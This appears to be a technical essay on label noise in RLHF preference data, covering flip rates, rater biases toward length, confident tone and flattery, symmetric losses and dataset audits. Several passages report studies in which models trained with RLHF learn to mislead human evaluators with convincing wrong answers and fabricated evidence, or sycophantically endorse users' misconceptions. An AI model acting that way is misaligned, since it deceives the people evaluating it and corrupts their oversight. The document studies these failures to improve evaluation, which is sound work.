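The amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² is the same as for a single comparison, so raising the flip rate from 0.30 to 0.45 requires 16 times as many comparisons. The result is the same, up to corrections of order 1/d, when label errors depend on the reward margin. It still assumes well-separated clusters, so Luo and colleagues' margin condition is the better guide for a dataset full of close comparisons.

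Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours, flipping up to half of the labels and averaging over ten runs. For statements about willingness to make acausal trades, the examples for and against lay far apart in the model's features, and accuracy held up until the flip rate was fairly high. Accuracy began falling steadily towards 50% at lower flip rates for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, where the two groups lay closer together. Results were similar when label errors depended on the margin.

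## Comparisons on which most raters are wrong

When raters err on a close comparison, enough labels will usually still reveal the better response, and a reward model that gets the order wrong does little harm. Neither is true of some comparisons that are hard to judge. Suppose a user uploads a forty-page lease and asks whether the tenant can leave early. One response says in two sentences that the tenant can, with six months' notice. The other is longer, better organised and full of quotes from the lease, but it misses an amendment on page 38 and concludes that the tenant cannot leave. The reward margin is large because the first response is right and the second could cost the user a lot of money. But a rater who stops reading before page 38 will probably choose the second.

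How hard a comparison is to judge depends on the raters as well as the two responses, while how close it is depends only on the responses. A property lawyer with an hour to spend on this comparison might find it easy.

Asking raters to judge the same pair twice does not reveal such errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If raters choose one response 80% of the time, independently in each session, the two sessions agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, whether that response is right or wrong. The researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs, because pairs first called "slightly better" had low consistency. This filter removes many close comparisons, but a rater convinced by the polished lease answer may call it much better both times.

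### What the theorem permits

If the correct lease answer is listed first, the clean posterior is 1, because the question has a factual answer. If four in five raters choose the polished but incorrect response, ρ₊ = 0.8. Raters drawn to polish would be right if the polished response were the correct one, so we can set ρ₋ = 0. The rates sum to 0.8, so the comparison satisfies the bounded-noise condition even though four in five labels are wrong.

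Because ρ₋ is zero here, the condition ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1 allows any ρ₊ below 1. If raters flipped 80% of labels in each direction, the sum would be 1.6 and the condition would fail. The condition therefore excludes raters who are usually wrong in both directions, but it can allow raters who are usually wrong in only one.

The noisy posterior is 0.2. With the true cap of 0.8, the collection rule of Cheng and colleagues assigns −1 only when the noisy posterior is below (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1, so it leaves the comparison out. If the developer instead assumes that no flip rate exceeds 0.45, the cutoff rises to 0.275. The noisy posterior is now below the cutoff, so the rule wrongly assigns −1 as the Bayes-optimal label. The same error occurs with any assumed cap below 0.6.

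Assuming a cap that is slightly too low does no harm. When the clean label never varies, an assumed cap c leads to a wrong label only if the true flip rate exceeds (1 + c)/2, which is 0.725 for a cap of 0.45. A developer could assume a cap of 0.8 to be safe, but the cutoffs would then be 0.1 and 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison would need a reward margin of about 2.2 to reach them, even if raters made no errors. With independent normal rewards of standard deviation 1, only 12% of comparisons have a margin that large.

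More labels from the same raters do not help. A majority of five would be wrong 94% of the time, and a majority of eleven 99% of the time. Extra votes also bring the estimate of the noisy posterior closer to 0.2, so a developer who assumes a false cap on the noise rate becomes more likely to certify the wrong label.

### Confident tone, length and formatting

Most raters will get a comparison wrong only if something draws them towards the worse response. Carelessness alone is not enough, because a rater who picks at random is right half the time.

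A confident tone can do this. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found errors in these shares of outputs:

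| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the sample was representative, crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the errors in authoritative outputs, compared with at most 57% in cautious ones. They had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The figures come from only about 60 outputs per style. The study also doesn't provide a flip rate, because nobody had to choose between a correct response and a wrong one. But it does suggest why raters might be fooled by the lease answer. In a separate part of the study, factual errors also lowered a response's overall quality score much less than refusals did.

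*JudgmentBench* comes closer to measuring a flip rate for length, because the researchers knew which output they had intended to be better. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of 30 legal tasks. In 1,530 comparisons, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience picked the intended better version 66.9% of the time. The better versions tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to reverse which was longer, and lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. If being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance.

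*JudgmentBench* therefore implies that length counted for about twice as much as everything else. The lawyers would have picked the better version slightly less than half the time when it was the shorter one, or about 45% of the time if the reversed pairs resembled the rest. Some of this preference for length may be good judgement, because better legal work is often longer and the regenerated versions may have gained substance as well as length.

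There is less evidence on formatting. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed with a human's and an AI's annotations about equally often, yet 43.9% preferred the AI's overall and 23.4% preferred the human's. The researchers attribute the difference to style and structure, but the annotations also differed in content.

### Flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested whether people prefer a correction to a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, it paired a response that agreed with the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so the test measured persuasion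 more than flattery.

The same study tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained partly on human judgements. On the hardest misconceptions, the model scored the false response above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the false response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The second comparison resembles the lease example, but the false responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

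People also like being agreed with. Participants in two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Choosing a response because it makes the rater feel understood is an error only if the question was which response gives better advice.

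Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first answered 81.9% of questions correctly, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy with one of the four. They rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. The policy topics had no correct answers, though, and the instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so the lower ratings may reflect the accurate version's tone.

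Preference datasets favor agreement with the user less strongly than these experiments might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much responses in three datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

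| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Among the HH-RLHF pairs in which one response was more agreeable, raters chose it 59% of the time, but the user was often right, so agreeing was appropriate. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open platform, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Their different results on invalid moral claims suggest that a developer can change raters' preference for agreement by changing who rates and what they are asked, though the prompts differed too. An average gap of this size could also come from a small group of comparisons on which nearly everyone prefers flattery.

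### Errors that take too long to find

Tasks with known answers provide the clearest evidence that most raters can be wrong. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about long passages. Each reader saw two possible answers and a language model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to choose. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

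They judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. These are the shares of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct:

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Questions | Human evaluations of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If people accept 70% of wrong answers on average, at least 40% of those answers must mislead more than half of the people who could judge them. If fewer did, the average would be below 70% even if they fooled everyone and the remaining answers fooled exactly half. Short deadlines probably contributed to these mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure among the reasons annotators may rely on superficial features.

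Reinforcement learning barely improved the accuracy of these seven-billion-parameter models. It made their wrong answers more convincing, with more consistent arguments and more believable fabricated evidence, and it made their wrong programs harder to read. A developer who collects new comparisons from the trained model would therefore probably get more cases like the lease, and a cap on flip rates that held for the first batch might no longer hold.

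### What symmetric losses can repair

Noise is asymmetric when the two labels have different flip rates. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simple case in which each label has a fixed flip rate below one half. They prove that, for a reward model, this noise is equivalent to noise with a single rate. Swapping the two responses reverses both the score difference and the label, so the loss stays the same. A developer can therefore shuffle the order freely, which averages the two rates. For the hurried rater with rates of 5% and 20%, the average is 12.5% if each position is equally likely to hold the better response.

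Nishimori and colleagues then use a symmetric loss, meaning one for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K at every z. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), for which K is 1. If z is the score difference in favour of the correct response and f is the flip rate, the expected loss is

(1 − f)ℓ(z) + fℓ(−z) = (1 − 2f)ℓ(z) + fK.

If f is below one half and the same for every comparison, noise only rescales the sigmoid loss and adds a constant, so the reward model with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones. This holds because correct and wrong labels have equal and opposite effects under the sigmoid loss. It doesn't hold for the logistic loss, under which a wrong label has a larger effect than a correct one when the model already favours the correct response.

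The method helps when flips are random. On pairs of handwritten digits with 40% of labels flipped, a model trained with the sigmoid loss picked the larger digit 68.8% of the time, against 58.3% with the logistic loss. Nishimori and colleagues also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on preference data with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-4o-mini preferred its responses to reference responses 60.7% of the time with the sigmoid loss and 55.5% with ordinary DPO. Without added flips, the figures were 63.3% and 60.3%, so the sigmoid loss already had more than half of that advantage.

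If the flip rate f varies between comparisons, then 1 − 2f acts as a weight on each one. The weight is 0.9 for an easy comparison with a flip rate of 0.05, 0.2 for the two legal memos with a flip rate of 0.40, and −0.6 for the lease with a flip rate of 0.80. When the weight is negative, the loss falls as the model scores the wrong answer higher, so a sufficiently flexible reward model learns to prefer that answer. Shuffling the order of the answers does not change this, because raters prefer the polished answer in either position.

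Nishimori and colleagues give an example that has this problem, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. That annotator's flip rate is 1 whenever GPT-3.5 gave the better answer and 0 otherwise, and a reward model could fit the labels perfectly by learning to recognise GPT-4's style. They leave comparison-dependent noise to future work. Even where their guarantee holds, it covers only the order of the scores, because symmetric losses do not recover reward margins.

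### Giving raters more help

A flip rate of 0.8 may reflect raters' lack of time or skill, in which case experts, tools or AI assistance could lower it. But the majority will be right only if the rate falls below one half, so lowering it to 0.55 would still leave most labels on the lease comparison wrong. At 0.4 most would be right, although a majority vote would need about 65 labels to be right 95% of the time.

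Expertise and tools did not remove the problem in the studies above. The *JudgmentBench* lawyers were experienced, but length still accounted for most of their advantage over chance. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study wrote slightly more tests for programs the model produced after reinforcement learning than for those it produced before, and spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540), but made more mistakes in judging them. Wrong programs often passed every test the programmers wrote.

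AI assistance has had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them consult a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

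That exception matters more for label noise than the overall result. Suppose raters defer to an assistant that is right 75% of the time. They are all right on three quarters of the comparisons and all wrong on the rest, so adding votes changes nothing. If each rater instead erred independently on a quarter of all comparisons, a majority of five would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Assistance can therefore lower the average flip rate while raising it to nearly 1 on the comparisons the assistant gets wrong. Showing raters arguments for both sides is promising because it works against these shared errors.

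In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people checked GPT-4's long answers online, and half of them also received guidance from the model on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which they review. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments used a 2023 model. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but people are also less likely to have knowledge that the models lack.

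Raters must also be willing to use the help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewing AI-suggested labels left more errors uncorrected when they had to supply a correction for each label they marked as wrong. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. A developer who relies on assisted raters to justify a flip-rate cap of 0.45 therefore needs to audit the comparisons on which the assistant is wrong, because flip rates there could be near 1 even if the average error rate is low.

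## Estimating flip rates from preference data

A developer checking a cap on flip rates has to know how often raters err and on which comparisons. Preference datasets often include only an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters chose the same response. Converting this into a flip rate requires assumptions that the developer cannot confirm from the agreement rate alone.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

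Suppose that every comparison has a correct label and that each rater errs at the same rate ρ, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − ρ)² + ρ² = 1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ).

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time, which would mean a flip rate of about 16%.

Now suppose that raters err 3% of the time on half of the comparisons and 40% of the time on the other half. They agree on 94% of the first half and 52% of the second, so the overall agreement rate is again 73%, but the average flip rate is 21.5%. The agreement rate determines only the average of (1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is a comparison's flip rate, and that average is 0.46 here. If no flip rate exceeds one half, the average flip rate could be as low as 16%, when all comparisons have the same flip rate, or as high as 27%, when raters never err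 on 46% of comparisons and guess on the rest.

A third label does not help to tell these cases apart, because the chance that three raters all agree, 1 − 3ρ(1 − ρ), can be calculated from the rate at which two agree. Three votes are enough to recover a flip rate shared by a whole batch of comparisons, but not to detect variation within the batch. Four votes can detect it, because they split two against two on about 11% of comparisons if every flip rate is 16%, and on about 18% if half the rates are 3% and half are 40%.

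Collecting more votes does not reveal errors that all raters share. The formula gives the same agreement for ρ and 1 − ρ, so raters who are wrong 84% of the time agree as often as raters who are wrong 16% of the time. If all raters make the same mistake on a fifth of the comparisons and overall agreement is 73%, the flip rate on the remaining comparisons is about 21% and the average flip rate across all comparisons is 37%.

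Raters could also agree 73% of the time without making any errors. If the Bradley-Terry probability is the clean posterior and the two rewards are independent normal draws, raters who make no errors agree 64% of the time when the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and 76% when it is 2.

### Published agreement figures

InstructGPT's developers also hired contractors from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did. They may have made fewer errors, or they may have made the same errors more often.

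Several studies report how consistency changes with the strength of the stated preference. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one response "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 where they had called one "slightly better" (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but the 95% intervals overlap (about 60% to 84% and 41% to 75%) and would be wider if they allowed for the small number of participants.

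*Llama 2* (2023) has far more data. Meta's raters chose a response and also graded how much better it was. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that Meta's separate helpfulness and safety reward models predicted correctly.

| Rater's grade | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |

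Meta's researchers say that human agreement is also higher on more distinct pairs, but give no figures. The decline in the reward model's accuracy does not show that raters err more on close comparisons, because accuracy against recorded labels falls when either the model or the rater is wrong. Near a tie, it would be low even if neither made mistakes. The same person also makes the choice and grades how clear it is, so a confident mistake is counted among the clear comparisons.

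Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagree by examining the individual labels in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, not counting cases in which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each.

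| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. Their evidence makes it hard to treat every minority vote as noise, but it does not give a flip rate. Their categories of disagreement describe how the responses differ, so "verbosity" includes both annotators who like detail and annotators who mistake length for accuracy. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses. Some annotators missed these mistakes, and others may have noticed them but thought they were minor.

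MultiPref also lets us compare kinds of raters, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each comparison. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, counting a tie as a separate answer. On 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these.

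Opposite unanimous verdicts on 9.2% of these comparisons do not establish that experts and crowdworkers judge differently, let alone that the experts are right. Two pairs of raters with identical skill would sometimes oppose each other by chance. Ignoring ties, if every rater errs independently 16% of the time, two unanimous pairs name opposite winners about 7% of the time. With the mixture of 3% and 40% error rates, the figure is about 10%.

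The same caution applies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. It defines agreement as the probability that two random judges agree on a random question, an average that can hide large differences between questions. Jha compared the judgments of the benchmark's authors with those of its recruited experts on 246 cases where each group was unanimous, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of them.

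Jha also found that the two groups in MultiPref did not differ more when the models that wrote the responses were closer in quality. The groups' majority labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51.4% of those between the most widely separated ones. These shares cover all comparisons, so they depend on a rule for breaking ties within each pair of raters. Disagreement may still concentrate on comparisons between responses of similar quality, because a better model can write the worse response to a particular prompt. But the result suggests that the quality gap between two models is a poor guide to which responses are close in quality.

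None of these studies shows that errors concentrate on close comparisons. The results from *Llama 2* and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could come from such errors, but they could also come from raters who have weak preferences and make no mistakes.

Published agreement rates can also be too high, because researchers often remove difficult comparisons before publishing a dataset. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded the items on which no consensus emerged. The formula would give flip rates of about 25% and 8% for these two figures, but the second is not a valid estimate because annotators no longer err independently once they have discussed the items. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree, and reports a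 Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where alpha measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing such items makes sense for a benchmark, which requires reliable answers, but they should be kept when estimating flip rates.

### Designing an audit

An audit starts by grouping comparisons into strata based on how close the responses are and how hard they are to judge, then drawing a random sample from each stratum. A developer can oversample rare strata, such as long legal answers, and then weight the results by each stratum's share of the dataset.

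Sorting comparisons by closeness is difficult before anyone has judged them carefully. Zhang and colleagues found that small differences between reward model scores do not identify the comparisons on which annotators strongly disagree. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divisive comparison has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen non-divisive one. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained to predict the spread of annotators' opinions did better, with the best reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

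Sorting comparisons first by features that anyone can see without choosing a winner is safer. These include length, the gap in length, and whether checking the answer takes specialist knowledge. The developer can also separate questions with uncontroversial answers from matters of taste, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did when it compared annotation methods with human labels. Experts can then grade how much better one response is, and the developer can sort the comparisons again by those grades. The original rater's grade is unsuitable because it shares that rater's errors.

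Next, at least four new raters from the original pool label each sampled comparison, working alone and seeing the responses in random order. Their votes estimate the noisy posterior. Asking some of them again a few days later shows how stable each rater's choices are.

Experts then settle a random subset of the comparisons, which must include some on which the raters were unanimous. Many projects send experts only the disagreements. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of recordings of AI agents using computers, three annotators judged each recording independently, and experienced researchers reviewed those on which the annotators disagreed. On the lease comparison, where the flip rate is 0.8, three raters would all choose the wrong answer 51% of the time, and experts who reviewed only disagreements would not see the comparison in those cases.

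The experts should not see the earlier labels, because an expert who knows that every rater chose the polished lease answer may not look for the amendment on page 38. *PairPref* (2026) describes an audit of its own materials that took suitable precautions. The researchers shuffled the situations and options, hid the original labels and automated judgements, let annotators answer "uncertain", and kept the judgements made before any attempt to reconcile them.

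The same audit shows that high agreement can be uninformative. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs in one check and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Cohen's κ, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was zero. Annotators who accept almost everything give no evidence that they would notice a bad pair. A developer can test whether they would by mixing in comparisons with known answers, including some where the wrong response looks better.

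Expert labels also contain errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), first-pass annotators checking medical text tended to find no error, while medical experts and fact checkers tended to find one. The groups judged different subsets, so this difference does not measure how many errors the first annotators missed. Chance-corrected agreement among the experts and fact checkers was also low, and the researchers recommend treating their judgements as an additional perspective rather than the truth.

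If experts err at rate e, independently of the raters, the share of recorded labels that differ from theirs is

d = ρ(1 − e) + (1 − ρ)e, which gives ρ = (d − e)/(1 − 2e).

For example, if raters disagree with experts on 25% of comparisons and the experts err on 5%, the implied flip rate is about 22%. The correction fails when experts share the raters' mistakes. A language model is not a neutral replacement for the experts. Jha tested three open-weight models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

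| Part of the audit | What it estimates | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater judges again | Stability of that rater's choices | Whether stable choices are correct |
| Four independent votes | Noisy posterior, and how much it varies | Flip rates and shared errors |
| Blind expert labels | Flip rates relative to the experts | Errors that experts share with raters |
| Votes and expert labels on the same comparisons | How flip rates vary within a stratum | Rare cases outside the sample |

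The developer should report a confidence interval for each stratum. If 16 of 100 recorded labels are wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 24%. If 40 are wrong, it runs from 31% to just under 50%, so 100 comparisons are barely enough to show that the stratum's average flip rate is below one half. The developer should also report separate rates for comparisons where the better response is shorter and where it is longer, because a preference for length would not show up in rates by position.

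The average flip rate cannot be used to test the bounded-noise condition, which applies to every comparison. A stratum with an average flip rate of 16% might have that rate on every comparison, or a rate of 80% on one fifth of them and zero on the rest. Four raters would all be wrong on about 8% of comparisons in the mixed stratum, but on fewer than one in a thousand if the rate were uniform. The votes and the expert labels need to cover the same comparisons to reveal this difference.

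Even a good audit can miss rare failures. If an expert checks 300 random comparisons and finds none on which all four raters were wrong, the true share could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or 10,000 comparisons in a dataset of a million.

### Estimates from models

Because expert labels are expensive, researchers often look for errors automatically. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags labels inconsistent with a classifier's predictions. They treat the share of flagged samples as an estimate of the noise rate and use such estimates to decide how much data their training method should ignore.

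| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The two largest figures are implausibly high for random error. If raters had flipped 48% of the labels in SHP at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 52% of the labels, but Meta's helpfulness model matched 80.0%. It also matched 72.0% of the labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, where a perfect model would match only 61% if labels had been flipped at random at the estimated rate. Meta trained the model partly on public preference data, so it may have learned some systematic errors. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of a balanced set of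 labels, so the SHP figure may mainly show that the classifier could not predict the labels.

The data format may explain part of the discrepancy. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training comparisons, half the number of samples in the table, so Pan and colleagues apparently split each comparison into two responses with separate labels. An annotator who chooses the less bad of two poor responses has made no mistake, but a classifier given only the chosen response may well predict a different label.

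Pan and colleagues got the low figures on the other three datasets, where they turned scores for individual responses into high or low labels. These labels are easier to predict than choices between two similar responses. A classifier can also learn the consistent habits of whoever supplied the labels, such as the language model that labelled UltraFeedback, and it will then flag few labels even if those habits are bad. The low figures are therefore weaker evidence that these datasets are reliable than Pan and colleagues take them to be.

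Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF comparisons in different random orders. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result across the models. This average, which they call preference strength, was negative for about 25% of the training comparisons. In one of these, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

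To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set, sorted the comparisons by preference strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. Strongly negative values therefore identify labels that another model also rejects. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share preferences, such as a preference for longer answers.

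These percentages are not flip rates at different degrees of closeness either. Preference strength depends on the recorded label, so when the models are right about which response is better, comparisons with wrong labels get negative values. Estimating the flip rate at a margin of 2 would require combining comparisons with strengths of +2 and −2. If there were 900 at +2 and 100 at −2, and the models were right about all of them, the flip rate would be 10%.

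The bottom fifth of the training data also contradicted the rest. A reward model trained on any tenth of the data from that fifth did worse than chance on the validation set, and one trained on data from the next fifth was right about half the time. Wrong labels would have this effect, but so would correct labels from people with minority tastes.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested what happens when a developer flips the labels that a reward model disputes. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They then flipped the labels it disputed, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, and used DPO to train language models on the original and altered labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the resulting models with one that had not learned from preferences.

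| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Disputed labels flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

They infer that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. If so, more than half of the disputed labels in HH-RLHF were wrong, which would be over 12.5% of the dataset. The improvement on TL;DR is too small to distinguish from sampling error with 4,000 test prompts. Even the larger improvement is indirect evidence, because consistent labels are easier to learn from whether or not they are correct, and a language model judged the outcome. The researchers used the flipped labels as the ground truth for all their other experiments, so the accuracies they report there measure agreement with labels that a reward model had already revised.

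A reward model's disagreement with the labels is a flip rate only if the model is always right. If it has accuracy a on clean labels and its errors are independent of the raters', it disputes a share

d = ρa + (1 − ρ)(1 − a)

of the recorded labels. A dispute rate of 25% implies a flip rate of 25% if the model is perfect, 19% if it is 90% accurate, 8% if it is 80% accurate and zero if it is 75% accurate. Even a perfect model disputes some error-free labels if careful raters can disagree. With Bradley-Terry choices and independent normal rewards of standard deviation 1, it disputes about 27% of them.

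Models trained on the labels also learn the raters' shared errors, so the independence assumption usually fails. In the earlier example with a short, accurate response and a long, padded one, 45 of 100 labels were flips, and the padded response got 69 of the 100 votes. If a reward model learned to prefer the padded response, its predictions would contradict the other 31 votes, of which 28 were correct. Flipping all 31 would raise the number of wrong labels from 45 to 70. Experts can still sensibly start with the labels that contradict the model's predictions, as long as they also check a random sample of the labels that match them.

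## From correct orderings to usable reward scores

If an audit shows that a preference dataset meets the bounded-noise condition, Cheng and colleagues' theorem guarantees a classifier that predicts the better response in each comparison. That classifier can label each comparison separately, but a reward model gives each response one score, and those scores must account for every comparison at once. Training a language model may also depend on the sizes of the score differences, which the theorem doesn't cover.

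Score differences add up, so if response a scores 1 point higher than b and b scores 2 points higher than c, then a scores 3 points higher than c. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of the rate p at which the first beats the second. Scores can therefore reproduce the recorded votes exactly only if the log-odds of the votes add up the same way, a condition that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* states in an equivalent form. Rater errors usually violate this condition.

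### How errors change the fitted margins

If both labels have the same flip rate below one half, the majority label stays correct but the margin shrinks. The table gives the log-odds of the recorded votes under two kinds of noise. In the first, the flip rate is the one used earlier, 0.45 · exp(−|margin|), so errors cluster on close comparisons. In the second, raters flip 10% of labels regardless of the margin.

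| True margin | Fitted margin, errors mostly on close comparisons | Fitted margin, constant 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 3.63 | 2.05 |

The first kind of noise shrinks a margin of 0.2 by about three quarters but a margin of 4 by only 9%. Constant noise compresses large margins most, because at least 10% of the votes always go to the worse response, so no fitted margin can exceed log 9, about 2.2.

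Shrinking every margin by the same factor would do little harm, because the margins would still add up. Uneven shrinkage is worse because they no longer do. With errors on close comparisons, two steps of 0.5 shrink to about 0.22 each, or 0.45 in total, but a direct comparison across the same distance gives 0.64, so no set of scores can match all three results.

Training can then only fit the votes approximately. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that training with the Bradley-Terry loss minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded and predicted win rates, weighting each pair by how often the dataset compares it. The choice of pairs therefore affects the scores even when votes are unlimited. In a simulation where no scores could reproduce the votes, predicted win rates were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points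 after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when scores could reproduce them.

Large margins are also hard to measure. An error of one percentage point in a win rate moves the fitted margin by 0.04 near a tie and by about 1 when the win rate is 99%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, conclude from a bound of this form that developers should compare responses that are relatively close in reward. Following this advice would produce more labeling errors if raters err most on those comparisons.

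### Distilled labels contain no sizes

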